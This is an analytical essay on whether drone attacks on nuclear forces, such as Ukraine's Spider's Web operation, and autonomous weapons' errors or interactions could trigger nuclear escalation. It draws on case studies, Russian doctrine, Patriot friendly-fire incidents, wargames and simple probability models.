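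The figures for aircraft hit may conflict less than they seem to, since a satellite picture shows a burnt-out bomber clearly but can miss a hole in a wing. The losses that matter for the nuclear balance are the heavy bombers. Starchak counts at least seven lost Tu-95MS, a propeller-driven bomber that Russia no longer makes. Ukraine also claims to have hit the newer Tu-160, but Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no images of one destroyed. Shortly before the attack, analysts estimated that Russia had 52 Tu-95MS in service. Kyrychevskyi reports in *Russia's arsenal of medium-range ballistic missiles Oreshnik is beginning to look significant* that the 2026 estimate is 45, a drop of seven that matches Starchak's count.

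Accounts also differ on how much of the attack was autonomous. CSIS wrote within days that the drones had found and struck their targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. But Ukraine's Security Service says in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* that it combined AI with manual control. It says some drones lost their signal and switched to AI, which flew them along a preplanned route, and that the warhead detonated automatically at the target. Maliuk says the service's best pilots gathered at a control point to carry out the attack, and he told reporters that the pilots had received specific targets. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces interviewed in Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'*, also understood that the pilots had picked the targets.

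On this evidence, people chose which aircraft to attack, and software took over when the radio link failed. Spider's Web was therefore mostly an attack by remotely piloted drones, so it is weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. It does suggest why an attacker would want such weapons. The pilots controlled their drones through Russia's mobile phone network, which Russia could have switched off around its bases.

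### Russia's response

Russia's defence ministry admitted that several aircraft had caught fire but said it had repelled the attacks elsewhere. Russian media reported little. A deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, urged the United States and Britain to prevent further escalation, and Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would have to respond. Russia responded with a conventional attack on Kyiv using 400 drones and 40 missiles, according to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Gottemoeller, 2026). That was fewer drones than the 472 that, by CSIS's count, Russia had sent at Ukraine on the night before Spider's Web.

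CSIS thought at the time that an attack on this scale might push Russia to send a nuclear signal, for example by firing another Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, wrote a year later that Russia had not even made a new round of open nuclear threats.

One explanation for Russia's restraint after Ukraine's drone attack in June 2025 is that the Kremlin had an interest in making the damage look small. Russia played down its losses, which made restraint easier at home, while Ukraine exaggerated them. Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, points out that Western media repeated Ukraine's figure of more than 40 aircraft before analysts cut it by more than half. If influential Russians believe an inflated figure after a future attack, they may press for escalation that the real damage would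 not justify.

Ukraine attacked Russian bombers again in July 2026, when its long-range drones flew about 800 km to Engels and cut the tail off a Tu-95MS, according to the Security Service's *Tankers, strategic bomber, oil depots and military facilities*. The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Irreplaceable Bombers Go Up in Flames* reported that satellite images show a second bomber put out of action there by the end of August. In November a Ukrainian air force spokesman said that Russia was moving its bombers again to keep them out of reach. The bombers can still return to European Russia within half a day to prepare another raid, according to *Ukraine's Strikes Put Russia's Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet.

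### Why the loss of bombers did not threaten Russia's second strike

Hoffmann estimates that Russia has about 700 launchers for strategic nuclear weapons. Roughly 60% are land-based missiles, nearly 30% are submarine missiles, and about 10% are heavy bombers, of which Russia has 60 to 70. If Ukraine destroyed seven Tu-95MS bombers, Russia lost about 1% of its launchers. Even if Ukraine had destroyed twenty, the loss would have been under 3%.

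Hoffmann argues that Russia never counted on these bombers to survive a nuclear war. They are slow to take off, need hours to reach their targets, can be shot down by air defences, and are kept at a few known bases. Russia's second strike depends on its submarines and truck-mounted missiles, which Spider's Web did not attack. Podvig likewise gives bombers "at best a supporting role" in retaliation and thinks they are mainly useful for showing power and readiness to act.

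*Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) estimates that Russia has 327 land-based missiles and another 208 on thirteen submarines, with about 2,000 warheads assigned to them in total. Russia could therefore lose all its bombers and still have far more than the tens or low hundreds of warheads that Glaser thinks would destroy a society.

CSIS uses a measure that makes the bombers look more important: 586 of Russia's roughly 2,830 strategic warheads (21%) are weapons for aircraft. But this total includes warheads in storage, and the drones destroyed aircraft, not warheads. The attack hurt Russia's conventional war effort more than its nuclear forces, because the same aircraft and crews fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine. Russia has no separate nuclear bomber fleet that Ukraine could have spared. This entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces seems to have calmed matters, because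 it gave Ukraine an obvious conventional reason for the attack. Podvig thinks Ukraine deliberately targeted bombers that take part in raids on the country.

The losses may still have slower effects. Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year, so replacing seven would take about seven years. Starchak warns that Russia might make up for them with more missiles. New START, the treaty that capped Russian and American launchers, expired in February 2026, and Russia had stopped inspections long before. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026*, found that upgrades to both missiles and bombers were well behind schedule, so a quick build-up looks unlikely. A shift towards missiles would leave Russia with fewer weapons that it can recall in a crisis.

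### The attacks on warning radars

In late May 2024, a year before Spider's Web, Ukrainian drones attacked two radar stations that detect ballistic missiles, one at Armavir in southern Russia and the other near Orsk, by the border with Kazakhstan. These stations are more central to Russia's nuclear system than the targets of Spider's Web. Satellite pictures showed damage to a radar building at Armavir but no clear damage at Orsk.

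The radars at Armavir face south, while missiles from American silos would come over the Arctic, which other stations cover. The attack therefore did not blind Russia to a first strike from the United States. It may have reduced Russia's ability to detect missiles from submarines in the Mediterranean or the Indian Ocean, and Russia has few warning satellites to fill such a gap. Losing a bomber slightly reduces what Russia could fire back, but losing a radar makes it harder to tell whether anyone has fired at Russia at all. In a crisis, that doubt is dangerous for a state that plans to launch on warning.

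Russia reacted more sharply to this attack than to Spider's Web. Ryabkov said Russia's response could be "asymmetrical" and that the United States was underestimating how serious it might be. CSIS attributes the difference to Western involvement. It argues that Russia stayed calm when Ukraine used its own drones to hit nuclear-capable systems, such as bombers in July and August 2023, and made threats when it saw, or thought it saw, Western help. This explanation doesn't fit the radar attacks well, because Ukraine used its own drones there too. The choice of target may have caused some of the alarm. But Washington was also about to let Ukraine fire American weapons into Russia, and Ryabkov's warning may have been partly about that. These causes can't be separated because so much happened in the same few weeks.

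American officials were also worried and told Kyiv so. Podvig said the United States had "probably hinted" that Ukraine should be careful with certain targets.

### Russia's 2024 doctrine

On 19 November 2024 Putin approved a new version of the document that sets out when Russia may use nuclear weapons. One condition is reliable information that an enemy has launched a massive attack from the air or space and that it is crossing Russia's border. The listed weapons include aircraft, cruise missiles and uncrewed aircraft. The 2020 version of this condition covered only ballistic missiles. Another condition, already present in 2020, is an attack on critical state or military sites whose loss would "disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".

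Spider's Web does not fit the condition on drones well, because the quadcopters took off inside Russia rather than flying across the border. CSIS says the operation met the second condition. Podvig disagrees, because the operation threatened neither Russia's existence as a state nor its ability to retaliate. The wording supports him, because losing a few bombers would not disrupt a missile launch. The radar attacks come closer to meeting the second condition, since a launch might depend on what the radars detect.

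Ukraine's ordinary raids fit the doctrine's condition on drones better than Spider's Web does. By 2026 Ukraine was sending long-range drones and cruise missiles into western Russia almost daily, sometimes in very large numbers. On a literal reading, the biggest raids could count as massive attacks across the border, yet Russia has not treated any of them as a reason to use nuclear weapons. The doctrine lists conditions under which Russia's leaders may consider using nuclear weapons, but it does not commit them to doing so, and its vagueness is meant to make enemies cautious.

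Under the new text, Russia will also treat an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear-armed state takes part or supports it. This is mainly a warning to the United States, Britain and France. Two days after Putin approved the text, and after Ukraine had fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia, Russia launched an Oreshnik missile with a conventional warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. CSIS reads the launch as a clear nuclear signal to Ukraine and its backers. Russia therefore sent its strongest signal of this period in response to Western missiles, and it has not responded comparably to any drone attack on its nuclear forces.

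### Nets over the missile submarines

By 2026 Russia was guarding against a similar attack on its submarines. Naval News' *Russian Nuclear Submarines, Thousands of Miles From Ukraine, Get Anti-Drone Defenses* describes a satellite picture from 12 May that shows fine netting over two Borei missile submarines at Rybachiy, on the Pacific coast 7,400 km from Ukraine. By August nets covered several types of submarine there, according to *Russian Nuclear Ballistic Missile Submarines Are Now Cocooned In Nets* (Trevithick, 2026). A photograph from a school visit to Gadzhiyevo, a northern base, also shows two older missile submarines under nets. Local social media users copied the photograph before the school removed it.

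The nets could stop the small quadcopters that Ukraine used in Spider's Web, but would do little against a long-range drone carrying tens of kilograms of explosive. Kristian Åtland of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, quoted in The Barents Observer's *Northern Fleet deploys anti-drone nets over nuclear submarines*, considers them a precaution and thinks missile submarines are unlikely targets. One of the two at Gadzhiyevo appears to be the *Yekaterinburg*, which left service in 2020 and probably has no weapons on board. If the navy is covering even that one, the nets don't reliably show where it expects an attack. They do indicate that Russian commanders no longer trust nuclear deterrence alone to prevent drone attacks.

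Ukraine has struck submarines in Black Sea ports, but none that carry ballistic missiles. The United States also worries about drone attacks on its submarines, though to a lesser degree. According to *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (Peck, 2026), the navy is looking for better ways to protect its missile submarines and their shore bases.

### India and Pakistan, and the attacks on Israel

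The only drone fighting so far between two nuclear-armed states took place in May 2025, between India and Pakistan. On 7 May India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, in retaliation for an attack two weeks earlier in which gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Over the next few days both sides sent drones across the border. India said Pakistan had used 300 to 400 drones at 36 places in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including the Israeli-made Harop, which circles over an area before diving at its target and can home in on radar signals. Both governments had reason to exaggerate these figures.

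The attack that came closest to Pakistan's nuclear forces was India's missile strike on 10 May against Nur Khan air base, which is near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's arsenal. The fighting stopped that day. Gottemoeller calls it the most serious conflict between the two countries since 1999. She says it ended quickly because fear of nuclear war brought in the United States. China also claims to have helped. India and Pakistan have an old agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of them every New Year's Day.

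Two nuclear powers have attacked each other with drones without using nuclear weapons. This is a single case, which lasted four days and ended partly because outsiders intervened. Aircraft and missiles did most of the serious damage, so the drones' effect on the conflict is hard to judge. They may have let both governments retaliate without risking pilots, or kept the fighting going between missile strikes.

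Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, has faced missile and drone attacks from Iran, Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iran targeted the reactor at Dimona, where Israel makes plutonium. Gottemoeller found nothing in Israel's official comments that resembled a nuclear threat. Israel had strong air defences and the United States was fighting on its side, so it needed its nuclear weapons much less than a state facing defeat would.

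### Drones over nuclear bases in Europe

Analysts believe the United States keeps nuclear bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. They think it has probably also kept them at RAF Lakenheath in England since July 2025. The governments do not confirm this. People have reported drones over several of these bases, and the quality of the evidence varies.

Lakenheath is the case with the firmest official confirmation. In November 2024 the US Air Force said that small drones had flown over and near the base, and over three others that it uses in England. US nuclear bombs had probably not yet arrived at Lakenheath. Russia was "highly likely" to have been responsible, according to a later report that Trevithick links to, but nobody has publicly identified an operator.

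The evidence is weaker for the sightings at bases that probably did hold bombs. At the start of November 2025 Belgium's defence minister said that drones had appeared over Kleine Brogel on several nights and that a jammer had failed to stop them. Later that month the Dutch defence ministry said that its troops had fired at drones over Volkel. The drones left, and the troops recovered no wreckage. At night people easily mistake aeroplanes, helicopters and even stars for drones, and one false alarm makes others more likely because people start watching the sky. The official statements make it plausible that drones flew over these two bases but don't prove it, and they provide even less evidence about who sent them.

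Physical evidence would be more conclusive, and it exists for some other incidents. Polish troops collected the wreckage of the Russian drones that entered Poland in September 2025. In August 2026 someone found a quadcopter carrying explosives next to a Ukrainian cargo plane at a German airport, and American officials traced it to a Russian intelligence service, according to a CNN report that Trevithick cites. There is no comparable find from a base that stores American bombs, and no public evidence of a drone attack on one.

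Such an attack probably could not reach the bombs, which lie in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, but it could destroy the aircraft that would carry them. Small drones are more likely to be used to observe how guards react and to test whether NATO can stop them.

### Was the fear of escalation exaggerated?

In Spider's Web, Ukraine hit several bomber bases soon after Russia had lowered its declared threshold for using nuclear weapons, and Russia did not use them. Within days, Mark Massa argued in a commentary for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that there is no empirical support for the idea that conventional attacks on a state's nuclear weapons put it under overwhelming pressure to use them. Many analysts had expected such pressure, perhaps before the state knew the extent of the damage, and Massa grants that their logic looks convincing. He thinks, however, that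 a state might well use nuclear weapons to stop an operation that was destroying a large part of its arsenal.

That exception weakens Massa's other suggestion that drones might help the United States threaten China's nuclear weapons and so reduce the number of extra warheads it needs. The drones would have to endanger a large part of China's arsenal, and Massa expects that a state might use nuclear weapons in that situation. Russia's reaction to losing about 1% of its launchers doesn't show how China would react to a threat that large.

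Gottemoeller, writing in Foreign Affairs, finds the same lack of response worrying. Russia had warned that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear reply, but it did not use nuclear weapons when Ukraine attacked them. Other states and armed groups can see this and may attempt more. A nuclear power whose warnings are ignored must then either let them lose credibility or face what she calls "unbearable pressure" to carry one out.

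Gottemoeller's claim that deterrence is weakening needs some qualification, because nuclear weapons have never reliably prevented limited attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel's forces in 1973, when Israel very probably had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. But cheap drones now let weaker states strike farther, and can reach Russian bombers in Siberia that used to be safe from a country like Ukraine. Gottemoeller also accepts that deterrence still works where the stakes are highest, since Russia and NATO have both avoided fighting each other directly.

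She also mentions that in 2022 Putin evidently came close to using a nuclear weapon to stop a rout of Russian troops in south-eastern Ukraine. His own generals' advice and pressure from China, India and probably the United States seem to have held him back. Russia apparently came closer to nuclear use over losing a battle on the ground than over losing bombers.

Massa and Gottemoeller disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Massa is mostly right about how a large nuclear power reacts to one limited attack. Gottemoeller is concerned with the danger of what the next attacker learns from a series of unanswered attacks, which would grow even if Massa were right every time.

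### What a few non-escalations can prove

Suppose that each episode had the same chance p of leading to nuclear use, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in n episodes would be

(1 − p)^n.

The record contains about six episodes of drone use against nuclear-armed states: the attacks on Russian bombers before 2025, the radar attacks, Spider's Web, the fighting between India and Pakistan, the attacks on Israel, and the later strikes at Engels. None led to nuclear use, but even if each had a 39% chance of doing so, all six would pass without it about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the count alone therefore cannot rule out any risk below 39% per episode. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 episodes without nuclear use.

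The six cases are also not independent. Four belong to one war and depended on decisions by the same president. If each war counts once, there are three cases and the upper limit on the risk rises to 63%. The true risk was surely far lower, but the reasons to think so come mainly from arguments like Hoffmann's about what Russia lost. The outcomes of the six cases add little support.

Survivorship can also distort the record. If one of these attacks had started a global nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so the absence of such a war is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. This problem applies only to the worst outcomes. If Russia had used a single nuclear weapon in Ukraine, billions of people would have survived to record it, so the fact that Russia did not is real evidence that the risk of limited nuclear use was not very high.

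Ukraine also chose its targets, and it had good reason to avoid those most likely to provoke nuclear retaliation. If Podvig is right that it attacked only bombers already taking part in the war, and that Washington had warned it against attacking others, then the record consists largely of attacks that careful people expected not to provoke a nuclear response. It cannot show what would happen after a careless attack, or after one by software that had misidentified its target.

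Submarines are the clearest example of a target outside that record. Each of the eight Boreis in the 2026 table carries 16 missiles with about 84 warheads. Two of them in port together have more than four times as many launchers as the seven bombers that Ukraine probably destroyed. A small drone might not sink a submarine, but damage to its missile hatches could keep it from sailing. Hoffmann expects that Russia would regard the destruction of even one docked missile submarine as crossing a significant threshold. Russia would still have its other submarines and its land-based missiles, so a nuclear reply would not be certain or even likely. But its leaders would have to consider, as they did not after losing some old bombers, whether someone was trying to take away their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

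Gough fears that Russia's restraint will lead Kyiv to assume, wrongly, that submarine bases and missile sites are equally safe to attack. In February 2025, less than four months before Spider's Web, his organisation, Open Nuclear Network, asked about fifteen specialists how likely various dangerous events were by the end of 2026. They gave a 23% chance that Ukraine would deliberately damage a Russian missile or launcher able to deliver nuclear weapons, the highest figure for any nuclear or radiological scenario they considered.

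## Could drones start or widen a war that no one intended?

For drones to start an unintended nuclear war, several things would have to go wrong in turn. First, a software mistake, or an unplanned interaction between two opposing systems, would have to kill people. The side that lost them, or its machines, would then have to hit back, and the fighting would have to spread until one government was close to defeat, or feared for its nuclear forces, and used nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars", the fastest version of this, among the dangers that analysts expect from military AI. The first steps have happened several times, but the last ones have not, so the evidence about them comes from wargames and from clashes in which people made the decisions.

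### When software mistakes a friend for an enemy

The best-documented mistakes by an automated weapon are those of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system that the United States built to shoot down nuclear missiles in an all-out war, when a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, had warned the army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode.

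Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) reconstructs what happened from the Royal Air Force's inquiry. As the jet descended, the Patriot's software classified it as a radar-homing missile, using criteria that were broad because they had to cover such missiles from all over the world. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had no data link to its headquarters and lacked a second set of identification codes. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the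 software might have reclassified the jet if they had waited. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the Patriot crew had followed its rules.

After this, commanders tried to restore a human check. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before firing. On 2 April radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that crews prepare, but a launcher in automatic mode fired at once. The missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In a third incident, which FlightGlobal (2004) also reported, a Patriot's radar targeted an American F-16 and the F-16 fired on the radar. The pilot had misread a machine's action and responded with force. The aircraft and the Patriot belonged to the same side, whose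 commanders could stop the exchange.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out how rare real threats had been. In the month of fighting, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. Two aircraft were lost, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but by Hawley's count, two of the Patriots' eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. In a crisis between nuclear powers that have not yet started fighting, there may be no real attacks, in which case every attack the software detects is a false alarm.

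People make the same kind of mistake. On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, whose six crew members all survived. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem*, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, says that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down all three in the confusion after an Iranian drone attack had killed six American soldiers. Most observers had first blamed a Patriot missile system, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* reports that friendly fire also brought down an American F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026.

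Automation can multiply errors, because every drone running the same software shares its flaws, whereas fatigue or fear affects pilots individually. How soon an armed force finds a flaw depends partly on how it develops the software. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents become more likely when operators can comment on a system only during final testing, too late to change its basic design. Drone makers in Ukraine can learn from daily combat. American and Chinese autonomous systems have never fought each other, so their designers would discover some flaws only in a real crisis.

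### When two machines react to each other

Software can also cause trouble without making an error. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on some autonomous weapons. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020), he argues that weapons built to fight other autonomous weapons will be especially hard to control.

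A commander wants to predict what an autonomous weapon will attack, and when. This is already difficult because combat may be unlike anything in the software's training data. When the opponent is another autonomous weapon, the enemy can exploit any behavior it can predict. Suppose a drone boat fires at any vessel that comes within 2 km. An enemy that learns this can keep its own boats 2.1 km away, or send in a decoy to make the drone boat waste ammunition. The designers can give the boat more freedom to improvise, but that makes it harder for its owner to predict too. Each side will also want its machines to decide faster than the other's. Aguirre concludes that the weapons would react to each other in ways nobody could foresee and too quickly for anyone to intervene, and that armed forces would come to see any built-in restraint as a weakness.

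These two aims do conflict, but designers have more options than Aguirre allows. They can keep a rule secret instead of making the boat erratic. They can also let it vary its route and timing at random while forbidding it to fire outside a fixed area or at a crewed ship. Interaction with enemy systems is a harder problem. Even an owner who understood the boat perfectly would not know how it would behave against a secret enemy system, because the owner could not test the two together.

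A simple model gives the conditions under which such an interaction would grow. Suppose one side's machines answer each hostile act with a acts of their own, and the other side's machines answer each of those with b. One full exchange multiplies the fighting by ab, and n exchanges multiply it by

(ab)^n.

If a and b are both 0.8, each exchange is 64% as large as the one before and the clash dies out. If both are 1.2, each exchange is 44% larger than the one before, and after ten exchanges the clash is 38 times as large. At ten seconds per exchange, that takes less than two minutes. This can happen even if neither government wants a war, and a programmer might consider 1.2 a sensible margin of safety. The growth ends when the drones or their ammunition run out, which could be soon in a small clash.

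The usual real example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by two American regulators, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% before soon regaining most of the loss. Each program had worked roughly as its owner intended. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to misleading other traders and their programs with orders that he meant to cancel, although economists disagree about how much this contributed to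 the crash.

In some ways a flash war would be worse than a flash crash. In the crash, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, prices then began to recover, and other exchanges cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades. In a war, no neutral operator could switch off both sides' drones, and deaths could not be reversed. But the comparison overstates how fast a war could spread, because drones, unlike electronic trades, have to travel. At 150 km/h, a drone would need more than 50 minutes to cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point. Machines could fight a clash in minutes where both sides' forces were already close together, but it could spread to another region that quickly only if a government also let software launch missiles.

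### How people reply in wargames

The American research institute RAND used a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) to examine whether making decisions at machine speed could cause equally fast escalation. In the game, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous forces, and the speed of those forces caused escalation that the players had not intended.

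To show resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. This resembles the game of chicken, in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window to show that only the other driver can swerve. If both drivers do this, neither can avoid the crash. RAND also thought machines would be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis.

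Before the game, the researchers had wondered whether machines might destroy each other without anyone caring, but the fighting went on until people died. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". One game can show that unintended escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used a design closer to an experiment. Seven teams, totaling 28 players with military experience, each had 30 minutes to plan a response to the same imaginary crisis. An enemy had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died.

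| What the teams did or said | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to recover the wreckage or bodies by force | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Wanted to punish the enemy | 0 | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |

This result would be unlikely by chance, even with so few teams. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is one in 35. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," but the drone teams still proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and, in one case, a threat to strike if there was another attack.

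A survey of 158 American officers produced the same pattern. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike, and on average preferred milder ones after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the aircraft's pilot had been rescued, so deaths do not fully explain the difference.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) warn that most wargames have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that players are more inclined to act than real leaders are. That inclination may have raised the number of strikes in Lin-Greenberg's games, but it does not easily explain why all the strikes came from teams that had lost a crew.

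A more serious limit is that Lin-Greenberg studied how a state reacts to losing a drone. In an unintended war, the drone would probably have killed someone, and the victims' government would decide how to respond. The results are worrying for that situation, because every team whose comrades had been killed chose to strike.

### How leaders have replied in real crises

Leaders have mostly behaved as the players did. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Donald Trump said the next day that he had called off a strike on Iran ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the drone's lack of a crew with preventing a wider war, and Trump said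 much the same. An Iranian commander claimed that an American aircraft carrying about 35 people had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If that is true, the drone made restraint easier for both sides, but it also gave Iran something it felt free to attack.

Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia and then, after a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, used a drone to kill Qasem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Hours later, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The contractor's death had contributed to a much more dangerous crisis than the earlier loss of a $130 million drone.

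Nuclear-armed states have shown similar restraint over drones. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. But when Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed rebels in Syria whom Turkey supported. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes how Russian fighters forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea in 2023. The United States protested but did not retaliate with force.

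The Russian drones that entered Poland in September 2025 posed a greater risk of widening the war, because Poland is a NATO member. About twenty crossed the border during a large attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot some of them down, and nobody died. Russia denied that it had intended to attack Poland, while Poland's government considered the incursion deliberate. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, rather than for military help under Article 5, and the alliance sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border.

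The response was restrained, but the same episode supports the fear that drones make governments bolder. It is hard to imagine Russia sending twenty crewed aircraft into Poland. It was also partly luck that no one died. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and at first many assumed it was Russian. NATO governments waited for evidence, which an automated reply would have left no time to gather, and by the next day they thought the missile was probably a stray from Ukrainian air defences.

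### Do crewless weapons make leaders readier to fight?

Lin-Greenberg accepts that leaders send drones on missions they would consider too dangerous for a crew, and that rivals are more willing to shoot drones down. In a later book, described in MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones add "new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning steps between doing nothing and risking lives. This is expected to make conflict more frequent but usually less intense, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than crewless ones.

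A critic who replied to Aguirre's article argued that governments go to war over national interests, whatever weapons they have, and that a lower threshold for small clashes need not mean more harm overall. The second point can be put into numbers. If each incident has a probability e of growing into a war, and there are n independent incidents, the chance of at least one war is

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If ten incidents with crewed aircraft each have a 1% chance of growing into a war, the total risk of war is about 10%. If drones triple the number of incidents but cut the chance per incident to 0.3%, the total risk falls slightly, to 9%. If they cut the chance per incident only to 0.5%, the total risk rises to 14%. Drones reduce the danger only if they lower the chance per incident by a larger factor than they raise the number of incidents.

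These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The evidence from downed drones suggests that e falls a long way when the only loss is a machine, so surveillance drones may make war between nuclear powers no more likely, and perhaps less. Armed drones, however, still endanger people on the other side. The government they attack has as much reason as ever to retaliate, even though the government that sends them has less to fear from starting a fight.

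Drones may also cause more incidents in places where incidents are already common. Breaking Defense describes a wargame, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, in which China and the United States both sent large fleets of drones into a crisis in the South China Sea. Existing rules for avoiding collisions require precautions that a crewless boat cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on board. Some agreements between the two countries cover only craft with crews.

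### How far would a clash spread?

Poor communication links slow the spread of a clash but make the first accident more likely. A war can spread at machine speed only if machines in different places are connected, and battlefield links are slow and unreliable. Jamming in Ukraine often cuts a drone off from its operator, so a network that could spread a clash along a whole front in seconds is a long way off. But jamming is also the main reason for giving drones more autonomy, and a drone without a link cannot receive an order to stop. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link to its headquarters, which made its mistake more likely.

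People also still make the larger decisions, and no government has publicly given software the authority to extend a war to a new country. An assessment by Harvard's Belfer Center estimated that the fully autonomous weapons planned for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from being ready. Simpler ones have come sooner, as the Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 showed. The assessment also predicted that senior American officials would limit the use of such weapons against a Chinese blockade for fear of escalation. That is a stronger argument than the five-year estimate, since it does not depend on how fast the technology improves.

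The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how a leader's decision can keep an unauthorised attack from escalating. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without authorisation from Moscow and killed its pilot. John F. Kennedy did not retaliate, although he said that the United States should destroy the missile sites if they fired on more aircraft. An autonomous weapon that killed Americans by mistake would leave a president with much the same choice. The other government could say, perhaps truthfully, that its software had failed, which would give both sides a reason not to escalate, but it could also say this after a deliberate attack.

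Clashes between nuclear powers have so far stayed limited. Chinese and Soviet troops killed dozens of each other's soldiers on their border in 1969. India and Pakistan fought for about two months in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, and again for four days in May 2025. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in 2020, and at least 24 died. In each case the governments had time to decide how far to go, and chose to limit the fighting. This record is a strong reason to doubt that one malfunctioning drone would lead to nuclear war, but it is weaker evidence that a clash would stay limited if hundreds of drones had sunk several ships before either government understood what was happening.

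Drones seem more likely to widen a war than to start one. The Patriot accidents, the losses over Kuwait and the incursion into Poland all happened during wars, when weapons were switched on and crews expected an attack. In peacetime a government can keep its autonomous weapons in storage or restrict them to self-defence, but it has strong reasons to loosen those restrictions once a war has begun.

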